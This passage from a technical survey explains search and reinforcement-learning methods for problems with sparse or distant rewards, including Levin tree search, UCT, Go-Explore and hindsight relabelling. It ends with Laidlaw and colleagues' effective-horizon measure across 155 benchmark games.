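The network was also trained with frequent rewards rather than a sparse one. It received 1 point for each box it pushed onto a marked square, lost 1 for pushing one off, received 10 for solving the level, and lost a little at every step. It trained for 3.5 billion steps. That is roughly enough to search a single level exhaustively to a depth of 16 moves, while the solutions LevinTS found averaged 40 moves.

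### Learning from solved levels

Orseau and Lelis removed the intermediate rewards in 2021. Their program starts with a random policy and tries 50,000 training levels, with a limit of 2,000 expansions on each. It trains its network on the solutions it finds and tries all the levels again. If a round produces no new solution, the program doubles the limit. After this training, LevinTS solved all 1,000 test levels with an average of 2,640 expansions, compared with about 6,600 in the 2018 test.

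Within each level the reward is as sparse as possible, since only a complete solution counts. The process works because some levels are easy enough to solve by nearly blind search, and their solutions contain information about the harder ones. Orseau and Lelis state that the process assumes problems of varying difficulty. Training on a thousand doors that each open only to a full code would not help with the next door if the codes were unrelated.

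In 2023, Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with many small lookup tables. Each table covers a few squares near the player, and the program multiplies their predictions. With these tables, LevinTS solved the 1,000 levels with an average of 2,132 expansions. It also solved all 3,332 levels of a harder set, at about 48,000 expansions each. The best earlier result on that set was 97.3%.

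The same method was also tested on Rubik's cube, which has one solved position among about 43 quintillion. Training began with cubes at most five turns from the solution and moved on to more scrambled ones. The trained program solved all 1,000 random test cubes, with an average of 498 expansions. Although the solved position is so rare, training could start close to it. The full-code door has no such easy version unless someone reveals part of the code.

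### Clues along the way

Signs of progress before the goal can also speed up a search. Orseau and colleagues (2024) call a node a clue if reaching it suggests that the goal may lie below it. Their algorithm, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every clue and divides its effort among these searches.

Suppose the binary tree has one goal at depth 20 and one clue at depth 10 on the path to it. Two searches to depth 10 take far fewer expansions than one to depth 20, so √LTS needs at most 4,096 expansions, while LevinTS may need 2,097,151. Each false clue at depth 10 can add as many as 2,048 expansions, and if all 1,024 nodes at that depth were clues, the benefit would disappear. Orseau and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can use such clues much more efficiently than √LTS does.

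They left open where clues should come from. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) trains a network to propose intermediate states to aim for. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating such states. One of its methods groups states by how they connect and spends more of the search on small, newly discovered groups. Another favours states that a network estimates to be close to the goal, and a third combines the two.

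On Sokoban this made little difference, with the combined method averaging 1,736 expansions and LevinTS 1,914. The gap was far larger on BoulderDash, a game in which the player collects keys and diamonds to open an exit. LevinTS solved ten of 100 hard levels, and all three new methods solved every level, averaging between 92 and 131 expansions. The comparison reflects training as well as search. Tuero and colleagues note that methods that did not complete training had largely uninformed policies. The same search works with a language model's probabilities as the policy, as in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026).

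### Monte Carlo tree search with no reward to follow

Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind AlphaZero, uses the rewards of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Each attempt starts at the root and moves at every node to the child with the highest score. In the best-known version, UCT, the score is

$$\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}},$$

where X̄ is the average reward of past attempts through the child, n is their number and m is the number of attempts through its parent. The second term is a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried.

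If every attempt has returned zero, X̄ is zero everywhere. All children of a node share the same m, so the child with the fewest visits has the highest score. UCT then tries all actions equally often, which is why Orseau and colleagues describe it as reverting to uniform search. On the binary tree, if UCT stores every node, it goes through all 1,048,576 sequences before repeating one. AlphaZero's rule multiplies the bonus by the policy's probability for the action, so without rewards it distributes visits according to the policy and is only as good as that policy.

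*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) reports the same effect on Frozen Lake, a grid that a program must cross without falling into a hole. UCT's values stayed at zero until an attempt reached the goal. Methods that also reward the search for random choices did better, because a hole leaves no choices and so gets a lower value even before the program has found the goal. UCT performed well on a sailing problem with frequent rewards.

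Late reward alone does not cause the difficulty. Board games give their reward only at the end, but every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so every attempt provides information about the positions in it. By contrast, *LightZero* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model, made little progress in a million steps on some simple grid tasks that rewarded only reaching the goal.

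### Rewards that point the wrong way

UCT can do much worse than uniform search when smaller rewards lead it away from the largest one. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, study a chain on which the program can continue or leave at every step. With 20 steps, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to zero at the last. Only continuing all 20 times earns a reward of 1.

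UCT first tries leaving and receives 0.95. Until it finds the reward of 1, attempts that continue average at most 0.90, so the bonus has to make up the difference. But the bonus contains only the logarithm of the number of attempts. If $n_d$ attempts have continued d times and D is the length of the chain, then before UCT first finds the top reward

$$n_{d-1} \ge \exp\left(\frac{n_d}{2D^2}\right).$$

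The same inequality applies at every step, so the number required near the start of the chain is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the chain's length.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, correct an oversight in the original proof and extend it to AlphaZero's rule. There the required number of attempts is roughly squared at each step, once it is large enough. For 20 steps and one common setting of the bonus, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷, whereas level-by-level search needs about two million expansions. (They print 2²⁰⁴⁸ for this case, which seems to come from using natural logarithms where the formula has base-2 ones.)

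Almost every attempt on the chain earns something, so it is not a needle problem. If only the final reward remained, UCT would try both actions equally often and succeed within about a million attempts. The smaller rewards make the problem harder by leading the search away from the best one, as in Droste and colleagues' trap problem. Orseau and colleagues show that even one misleading reward can have this effect. With a reward of 0.5 next to the root and the goal at depth 20 on the other side, a search with AlphaZero's rule can need at least 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, attempts.

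These results are worst cases, and a program can avoid the one for the chain by never repeating a finished sequence. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest an infinite tree, where no sequence ever finishes. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such results do not explain why UCT succeeds at Go with a limited number of attempts.

Coquelin and Munos propose safer rules, but the regret bound for one that treats every complete sequence as a separate option still grows with $2^D$. They get a better bound when sequences with the same beginning earn similar rewards, because a few samples are then enough to rule out a whole branch. This doesn't help in a needle problem, because a branch whose samples all earn nothing may still contain the one rewarded sequence.

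### What a learned value estimate changes

AlphaZero and its successors also use a network's estimate of how good a position is. In a single-player puzzle, the estimate can be the number of steps left to the goal. This estimate guides the search while the rewards are still zero. With a perfect estimate, a planner would expand only the 21 nodes on the path to a goal at depth 20. But the network has to learn from problems the program has already solved, and the proof that UCT's averages approach the true values does not apply when estimates replace rewards.

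Orseau and Lelis combine an estimate h with the policy in a method called PHS*. It expands nodes in increasing order of

$$\frac{d + h}{\pi^{\,1+h/d}}.$$

The formula predicts the LevinTS cost at the goal, assuming the probability keeps falling at the same average rate. For a node at depth 10 with a probability of 1/1,024 and an estimated ten steps to go, it gives 20 × 2²⁰.

They compared it with LevinTS and with PUCT, the kind of Monte Carlo search that AlphaZero uses, after training each on the problems it solved.

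| Method | Sokoban, 1,000 levels | Average expansions | Sliding-tile puzzle, 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | 229 | 10,021 | 0 |
| LevinTS | 1,000 | 2,640 | 9 |
| PHS* | 1,000 | 1,522 | 1,000 |

The averages cover only solved Sokoban levels. PUCT had both a policy and a value estimate, so having an estimate was not enough. It struggled partly because of the computation it needs. It returns to the root for every new node, and within seven days of training it had not learned a good policy or a good value estimate.

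On the sliding-tile puzzle, the value estimate seems to explain why PHS* solved every problem and LevinTS almost none. But two years later LevinTS solved all 1,000 problems with lookup tables for its policy and no value estimate, so a better policy was another way to solve them.

A poor estimate can make search slower. On a third puzzle, from the game *The Witness*, PHS* needed 782 expansions on average and LevinTS 520. Tuero and colleagues found a much larger effect on a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, in which visiting a city twice makes the puzzle unsolvable. Weighted A*, which uses a learned distance estimate but no policy, averaged 180,381 expansions, compared with 217 for LevinTS. On BoulderDash, however, Weighted A* solved all 100 levels and LevinTS only ten. Their combined method, which uses a policy, a distance estimate and the connections between states, solved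 every test problem in both games, averaging 56 and 93 expansions.

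## Learning experiments with a single distant reward

Researchers have built learning problems in which random actions almost never reach the reward, then changed one factor at a time to see what makes learning possible.

### A lock with 100 steps

In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Misra, Henaff and colleagues built a combination lock with ten actions and up to 100 steps. At every step, the learner is in one of two good states or in a bad one. Each good state has one right action, which leads at random to one of the next two good states. Any other action leads to the bad state, from which the learner can't return to a good one. Only the right action at the last step earns the full reward of 1, so the probability of earning it by random play over 100 steps is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

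The lock has other difficulties too. A learner that leaves the path has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 0.1, which may teach it to leave again. It also observes its state only through a list of 128 numbers that mixes the state and the step with random noise, so it practically never gets the same observation twice.

No fixed sequence of actions opens the lock reliably. The two good states at a step usually have different right actions, and chance decides which state the learner reaches. On average, the right actions differ at 90 of the 100 steps, and a fixed sequence then succeeds with a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁰. Trying every action sequence, which eventually solves any deterministic problem, doesn't work here, so the learner needs a policy that responds to what it observes.

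Misra and colleagues gave each method up to 10 million attempts to learn a policy worth at least half of the best possible reward.

| Method | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PCID, an earlier method for noisy observations | none |
| A2C and PPO | 3 steps |
| A2C and PPO with a novelty bonus | 25 steps |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

A2C and PPO are standard methods that make an action more likely when it has led to more reward than expected. They explore only by choosing actions partly at random. On average, random play opens a three-step lock once in 1,000 attempts and a ten-step lock once in 10 billion. On the longer locks, both methods ended up collecting only the reward of 0.1.

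The novelty bonus, called random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's outputs from the observations collected so far. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar observations, and the learner receives it as an extra reward. Random play opens a 25-step lock with a probability of 10⁻²⁵, so the bonus clearly helped, but it was not enough for a 50-step lock.

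HOMER, the method that Misra and colleagues propose, works through the lock one step at a time:

1. It runs policies that it has already trained to reach the previous step, then takes one random action.
2. It trains a network to tell real transitions from fake ones, which pair an observation and an action with a next observation from elsewhere in the data. The network has to sort the observations into a small number of groups, and it does best when each group contains observations that the learner reaches in the same way.
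3. It trains a policy to reach each group by inventing a reward, as Jin and colleagues' method does for each state.

Once HOMER has policies for every step, it uses them to look for the real reward. Suppose it has one policy for each of the three states at some step. Two of the three policies stay on the path, and a random action from there is right one time in ten, so about one attempt in 15 gets a step further. This chance is the same at step 90 as at step 5. The recorded visits fit this explanation, since HOMER reached late steps nearly as often as early ones, while the other methods reached later steps less and less often.

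HOMER's guarantee holds only if no two hidden states can produce the same observation. Its bound on the number of samples needed also grows with the number of hidden states, which is only 299 in the 100-step lock but would be enormous in a tree of that length. Because Misra and colleagues designed the lock, the test shows that HOMER can work but not how often real problems suit it.

### Chains that a network can guess

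A problem with one rewarded sequence can still be easy for a neural network if the sequence is simple. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) compared two versions of a chain, a combination lock with two actions per state. In the ordered version, which is the usual test, the same action is right in every state. In the shuffled version, the right action for each state is chosen at random and then stays fixed.

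Random play does equally well on both versions, but an ε-greedy learner with 5% random actions solved the ordered chain and learned nothing on the shuffled one, even when that chain was short. Moerland and colleagues attribute this to generalisation, because a network that prefers one action in one state tends to prefer it in the others.

As a rough calculation, suppose a network prefers the same action in every state of a 100-state chain, which takes 99 right actions to cross.

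| Policy | Ordered chain | Shuffled chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Always the same preferred action, 5% random actions | 8%, if the preferred action is the right one | about 10⁻⁷⁹, if it is right in 50 of the 99 states |

The network's tendency makes the ordered chain easy and the shuffled chain far harder than it is for random play. A method that solves only the ordered chain may therefore have explored very little. The ordered chain still has some value as a test, because methods that track uncertainty beat ε-greedy on it too, particularly when the chain is longer.

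A year later, the same researchers solved the shuffled chain with 100 states. In *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2018), the network predicts a range of possible returns for each action, and the learner favours actions whose range extends highest. All the ranges start wide. A wrong action ends the attempt with no reward, so its range soon shrinks around zero. The right action leads to a state whose returns are still uncertain, so its range stays wide for longer.

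The method therefore uses where attempts end to find the path before it receives any reward. This information is available at the lockout door but not at the full-code door.

### Starting near the reward

Another way to raise the hit probability is to start attempts closer to the reward. Suppose that a learner begins one step before the end of a lock. It finds the right action with a probability of 1/A, or after A attempts on average. It then starts one step earlier, where it again has to discover only one action, because it already knows what to do next. After H such stages it has needed about

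$$A \times H$$

attempts, compared with $A^H$ from the usual start. For a deterministic lock with ten actions and 100 steps, that is 1,000 attempts instead of 10¹⁰⁰. The saving depends on the learner remembering the later steps. If it forgot them each time the start moved back, it would again have to guess the whole sequence at once.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) tested a standard learner on a lock with two actions. The number of steps it needed grew exponentially with the length of the lock when it began from the usual start, but with the square of the length when the starting point moved back gradually from the end. The growth is quadratic in the second case because a longer lock has more stages and the attempts in the later stages are also longer.

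Salimans and Chen took the starting states from a recording of successful play. Such states can reveal most of the answer. At the full-code door, the display one press before the end shows 294, which is three of the code's four digits.

Researchers have also tried to find such states without a recording, by taking random actions from a known goal. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) point out in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this works only if the program can choose where attempts start and can reverse its moves. On a lock, random actions from the last state never lead back to an earlier one.

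### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of such methods is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing the first level requires visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms and collecting three of its four keys. The player must also save two of the keys until the third-to-last room.

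To reach the first key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of reaching it is the product of the chances of completing each of these five stages. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, never scored above zero in training. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, also scores zero.

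Salimans and Chen recorded one demonstration worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. At first, the program started each attempt near the end of the recording. The starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the program scored 74,500 from the normal start of the game. They ran this training only once, so they couldn't measure how reliably it works.

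The game has no randomness, so a program could earn 71,500 points just by replaying the recorded actions. A better test is whether the policy can cope with changes. When each frame had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, a standard test known as "sticky actions", the average score fell to about 10,000. The method also worked much worse on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. The learner rarely reaches the exact states in the recording, so it has to recognise similar ones, and Salimans and Chen suspect this is harder in those games because of how they look.

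### Returning to stored states

Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), finds its own route instead of using a recording. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It picks one, restores the simulator to that state and takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous action so that it moves in a consistent direction. It adds any new kind of state to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it uses a version of Salimans and Chen's method to train a policy that can cope with sticky actions.

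Suppose a reward is ten stages away and each burst of random actions has a 1 in 100 chance of completing the next stage. A program that must complete all ten in a row would succeed with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it can save its progress after each stage, it needs about 1,000 bursts. In practice it needs more, because it doesn't know which saved state is the most advanced and divides its attempts among many.

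The archive can't hold every possible screen, so the program groups similar states into "cells". In one version, a cell is a small, coarse copy of the screen. In another, the designers define it by the level, the room, the player's position and the keys held. The choice of version greatly affected the score.

| Method | Score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,753 |
| Best earlier program | 11,618 |
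| Go-Explore, cells from the screen, restored states | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, hand-designed cells, no restored states | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore, hand-designed cells, restored states | 1,731,645 |

All the program scores in the table come from tests with sticky actions. The highest exceeds the human record of 1.2 million that Ecoffet and colleagues cite. Hand-designed cells raised the score about fortyfold, partly because they also helped the program choose where to return. Without restored states, the program must learn a policy for returning to a chosen cell. It scored lower this way, but the difference doesn't exactly measure the value of restoring states, because the two versions trained differently and the lower score was still rising when training stopped.

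A test with a simulated robot arm shows more clearly how returning to earlier states helps. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for success. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A program that used the same hand-designed cells as Go-Explore, but received a bonus for visiting rare ones, also found none. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves with a fiftieth as many frames, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. The program with the bonus could recognise new states and was rewarded for touching the object, but it never learned to grasp it reliably, so it kept failing before it reached the states it needed to explore.

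An archive would help as little as a simulator does at the full-code door, because the program would still have to try the final presses one by one.

### The game since 2025

Recent methods still use the same aids. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore's hand-designed cells and reads the level, room, keys and position directly from the game's memory. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores with a group of copies of the game and regularly replaces some of them with clones of the leading copy, so it also needs a simulator that can copy its state.

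*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* also describes a bug that makes scores harder to interpret. In the middle room of each level, a player who jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key but receives a reward. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so a program can repeat this forever and raise its score without finishing the level. The method avoids this by never choosing as the leader a copy that has triggered the bug.

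Methods that learn from a novelty bonus without restoring states progress more slowly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says most of them never score in the game. The paper's own method, which rewards a learner for improving its predictions, reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. A third method, Never Give Up, scored zero in 50 million steps. By Salimans and Chen's estimate, random play should find the first key about 100 times in that many steps, so the zero may reflect a problem with the paper's re-implementation of Never Give Up.

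*JAXtari* (2026) describes a simulator that could help researchers study why the game is hard. It has switches that remove enemies, prevent damage from falls or reveal dark rooms, and one that adds points for killing enemies. Researchers could change the transitions without changing the rewards, or the reverse, to help separate the effect of the distant rewards from that of the deadly mistakes.

### Relabelling failures as successes

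The methods above help a learner reach the reward, while hindsight experience replay lets it learn from attempts that don't reach it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, demonstrate the method on a string of n zeros and ones. Each action flips one bit, and the learner has n steps to turn a random starting string into a random target. It receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. The learner is told the target, so it only has to discover how to reach it.

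An attempt visits at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit strings. The chance that it reaches a random target is therefore at most 1 in 585 for 13 bits and 1 in 22 trillion for 50 bits. DQN alone solved the problem for up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight experience replay solved it for up to 50.

The method stores each attempt twice, once with its original target and once with the string it ended on as the target, so the second copy is always a success. Relabelling gives the learner examples of how to reach many different targets, although it doesn't change the attempt's probability of hitting its original target. A network can learn a general rule from these examples, such as flipping any bit that differs from the target. As it learns the rule, it becomes more likely to hit targets it has never reached.

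Ordinary DQN's 13-bit limit depends on the amount of training. In Çapanoğlu (2021), *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Sparse Reward Settings*, DQN failed at ten bits. PPO failed at 13 bits after 50,000 steps, in which random play would average at most about seven successes. DQN with relabelling still learned at 13 bits, although its results levelled off well short of perfect. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) shows the same pattern with a different learning method. Eight bits were learnable without hindsight, but at 16 bits relabelling was important for stable learning.

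Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions. The standard method failed at all three tasks, and adding a novelty bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. For lifting, half of the training attempts began with the object already in the gripper, though the researchers later found this was unnecessary if they sometimes placed the target on the table. Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every attempt, but the arm learned faster with varied targets.

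Relabelling requires a way to tell which goal a state satisfies. More importantly, success at other goals has to teach the learner something about the real one. At the full-code door, relabelling can turn an attempt that enters 1234 into a success at the goal "enter 1234". The learner will soon be able to type any code, but it still won't have learned which one opens the door.

Relabelling can also fail when the learner knows its goal. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirms that relabelling works with 50 bits, but reports much worse results when a point has to move to a target in a space with many dimensions. Each axis runs from −1 to 1, and the point must come within 0.1 of the target. The target region fills up to 0.8% of the space in two dimensions, but less than a trillionth in ten.

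Researchers still use bit-flipping as a test. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (2025) applies relabelling to AlphaZero-style tree search on bit-flipping, mazes and the task of finding equations that fit measurements. Relabelling gives the network successful examples to learn from even when the search has not reached the real goal.

### One goal and no rewards

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that always aiming for a hard goal can work better than practising on easier goals first. Their learner receives one observation of the goal, such as a block in the correct bin, and no rewards. They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze.

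Random play never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task, so its chance of success per attempt is probably below 1 in 200,000. The learner first succeeded after the following number of attempts, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 15,895 |
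| Crossing a spiral maze | 11,724 |

The method, single-goal contrastive learning, trains two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a possible future state. Training makes the two lists match closely when the future state came later in the same attempt and poorly when it came from elsewhere. The learner then chooses actions whose list best matches the goal's. On the arm tasks, it learned to move the hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up, all before its first success.

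The other methods Liu and colleagues tested, including hindsight relabelling and a standard learner with a detailed reward for progress, rarely reached the goal. Only a method that proposes intermediate goals had some success, in the maze. Contrastive learning did worse with a set of goals chosen by people, from easy to hard, than with the single hard goal. But the single goal was not sufficient by itself, since exploration became much less effective when the researchers replaced the two networks with one that took the state, action and goal together.

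*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a first explanation of why the method explores so well. The learned lists of numbers act as an internal reward, which encourages exploration until the learner reaches the goal and then encourages it to return there. The paper's experiments trace this behavior to the compact way the method represents states, not to neural networks as such. The effect resembles that of Koenig and Simmons's penalties, which also change a learner's preferences before it has found any reward.

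The method needs an observation of the goal, and the goal must be reachable. When Liu and colleagues gave the learner an unreachable goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal, but got stuck and left many states unexplored.

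## Measurements across benchmark games: sparse reward, delayed reward and many good policies

Researchers built most of the problems described so far to be hard for random exploration, so we can't use results on them to estimate how often learners meet such problems. To find out, Laidlaw and colleagues took 155 tasks from three popular benchmarks, worked out the complete rules of each, and tested which properties predicted whether standard learners would succeed.

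### Writing out 155 games in full

The BRIDGE collection has 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid. Procgen is a set of simple video games with computer-generated levels. MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal, sometimes by finding keys and opening doors. The tasks have between 3 and 18 actions and last between 10 and 200 steps. None of them has any randomness, so the same actions always produce the same result.

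For each task, a program kept a queue of states it had not fully explored. It set the game to one of these states, tried each action, and recorded the reward and the next state in a table. It then merged states that had the same screen, the same rewards and the same next states. The largest tables have tens of millions of states, and building and analysing one table took up to five days. With a complete table, one can calculate the exact value of every action under the random policy and under the best policy, whereas a learner can only estimate these values.

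Laidlaw and colleagues shortened the games to keep the tables manageable. In almost all the Atari tasks, the agent can take two actions per second, so ten steps cover five seconds of play.

### An algorithm that relies on random play

Laidlaw and colleagues measure difficulty with a deliberately simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It chooses the first action as follows:

1. List every sequence of k actions.
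2. Try each sequence m times, finishing every attempt with random actions.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence, and keep the first action of the best one.

GORP then fixes that action, chooses the second in the same way, and continues to the end of the attempt. It makes H choices in all. Each one takes $A^k m$ attempts of H steps, so the total number of steps is

$$H^2 A^k m.$$

Let $m_k$ be the smallest m that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy when it searches k steps exhaustively. The effective horizon is

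$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right).$$

The logarithm converts the number of random attempts into an equivalent depth of exhaustive search. With ten actions, for example, 100 random attempts per sequence take as much computation as searching two steps deeper. At the best k, GORP takes $H^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps, so the effective horizon replaces the full horizon in the exponent of the worst-case bound.

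### Sparse and delayed reward on the keypad

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the measure with three model problems, which can also be applied to the four-digit keypad. In the first, only the complete code earns a reward. In the second, each right key earns a point immediately, until the first wrong key. In the third, the program earns the same points but receives them all after the fourth press.

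When only the complete code is rewarded, random attempts succeed so rarely that GORP with k = 1 needs 694 of them per key for an even chance of getting all four digits right, counting ties as failures. The effective horizon is then 1 + log₁₀ 694, or 3.84. It is almost the same if GORP searches two or three presses exhaustively, and exactly 4 if it searches all four.

If each right key earns a point, one attempt per key is enough. The right first key always earns at least one point and the others earn none, and the same is true at each later press, so the effective horizon is 1. Giving all the points at the end doesn't change this, because GORP uses only the total reward of each attempt.

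| What earns a reward | Value of the right first key under random play | Attempts per key | Effective horizon | Key presses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete code | 0.001 | 694 | 3.84 | 111,040 |
| Each right key, paid at once | 1.111 | 1 | 1 | 160 |
| Each right key, paid at the end | 1.111 | 1 | 1 | 160 |

Delayed reward alone doesn't make random sampling fail. In the third problem, the program receives no reward until the last key press, but it can still learn from random play which first key is right.

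For other problems, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the number of attempts GORP needs per sequence is at most a logarithmic factor times the largest value of

$$\frac{Q(s,a)\,V^{*}(s)}{\Delta(s)^2}$$

over the states that an optimal policy visits. Here Q is the value of an action after k − 1 steps of value iteration on the random policy's values, V* is the best possible value, and Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. The formula applies when rewards are never negative and the actions with the highest Q are optimal. It follows from the usual rule for comparing averages. A total reward that lies between 0 and V* and averages Q has a variance of at most Q × V*, and the number of samples needed to detect a difference of Δ grows with the variance divided by Δ².

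When only one sequence is rewarded, the value and the gap at the first step are both $1/A^{H-1}$, so the ratio is $A^{H-1}$ and the effective horizon is about H. When each right action earns a point, the value is at most 2, the gap is at least 1 and V* is H, so the ratio is at most 2H and adds only its logarithm to the effective horizon.

The Atari game *Freeway*, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, is an example of delayed reward. In the 50-step version, a planner with a fixed lookahead would have to look 44 steps ahead to choose well. But the effective horizon is at most 8.1, because some first moves lead to more crossings than others even when the later moves are random. PPO found an optimal policy in about 329,000 steps and DQN in about 40,000, while the worst-case bound for a task of this size is about 10²⁵.

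The effective horizon measures how hard a task is for learners that explore at random, and the same task may be much easier for a more systematic learner. GORP, for example, needs as many attempts at the lockout door as at the full-code door, because it does not use how long each attempt lasted.

### How often random play points the right way

Laidlaw and colleagues used the complete tables to check whether always taking the action with the highest exact value under the random policy would be optimal. They also ran PPO and DQN for up to five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117, and at least one of the two succeeded in 119.

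| Highest value under random play is always optimal | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| No | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

In two-thirds of the tasks, the values of actions under random play are enough to identify the optimal ones. PPO solved 77% of these tasks and 29% of the others. In the 15 others that it solved, looking a few steps ahead was enough to correct the misleading values.

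The two-thirds figure needs some care, because the needle problem passes this test too: a program with exact values would open the full-code door at once. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the same holds for any task in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. An action has a positive value under random play whenever the goal is still within reach, and any such action is optimal because arriving sooner earns nothing extra. All 33 MiniGrid tasks are of this kind, so they pass automatically. The proportion differs greatly between the benchmarks:

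| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 33 | 33 (100%) |
| Procgen | 55 | 42 (76%) |
| Atari | 67 | 29 (43%) |

*Montezuma's Revenge* also passes, so exact values would lead a program to the reward, but the program can't estimate them accurately enough from random attempts. The BRIDGE version lasts 15 steps, or six seconds, and its effective horizon is at most 8.2. With 18 actions, that bound corresponds to about four trillion steps of GORP. Neither PPO nor DQN solved the task in five million steps, and GORP failed in 100 million.

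In 36 of the 60 tasks that PPO failed to solve, even exact values would lead a program to a wrong action. These tasks resemble the keypad with a decoy key more than the full-code door. In the ten-step versions of *Asteroids* and *Centipede*, for instance, a program has to search seven steps exhaustively before the values lead it to the right actions. In this collection, misleading values accompanied PPO's failures more often than values that were correct but too small to estimate.

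### Comparison with other measures of difficulty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other ways to predict how many steps a learner needs:

- The worst-case bound uses only the number of actions and the horizon.
- The covering length is the number of random attempts needed for an even chance of having tried every state-action pair.
- The planning window is the number of steps a planner must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.
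- The S × A × H bound applies to a learner that systematically seeks out untried actions.

The next table gives the results for PPO, with DQN's in brackets. The rank correlation is 1 when a measure puts the tasks in the right order of difficulty and 0 when there is no relation. The typical error is the factor by which the prediction was off in the median task. The rank correlation and typical error cover only the tasks that the learner solved. The last column is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen solved task as easier than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing would give 0.5.

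| Measure | Rank correlation | Typical error | Solved ranked as easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 (0.15) | 72 billion (55 billion) | 0.57 (0.67) |
| Covering length | 0.35 (0.27) | 6.3 million (3.9 million) | 0.78 (0.86) |
| Planning window | 0.69 (0.58) | 110,000 (80,000) | 0.78 (0.88) |
| S × A × H | 0.26 (0.31) | 20 (31) | 0.68 (0.67) |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 (0.74) | 31 (67) | 0.92 (0.92) |

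For comparison, the number of steps PPO needs has a correlation of 0.77 with the number DQN needs. The effective horizon therefore predicts how many steps each algorithm needs about as well as the other algorithm's step count does.

Both the planning window and the effective horizon are based on exhaustive search over the first few steps, but only the effective horizon accounts for later rewards, using random play. It is the shorter of the two in 82% of the tasks, and it predicts better on every measure in the table. The learners seem to benefit from rewards delayed well beyond the point where exhaustive search would be feasible.

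The S × A × H bound has the smallest typical error, but it ranks the tasks poorly. A learner that tries everything needs many samples when a task has many states, but PPO and DQN can find a good policy without visiting most of those states.

The effective horizon has a smaller advantage in predicting only whether DQN will succeed. With the best possible cut-off, it is correct for 86% of the tasks, compared with 85% for both the covering length and the planning window. Always predicting success would be correct for 75%, since DQN solved 117 of the 155 tasks. The difference is clearer for PPO, where the effective horizon is correct for 86% of the tasks, the covering length for 72% and the planning window for 75%.

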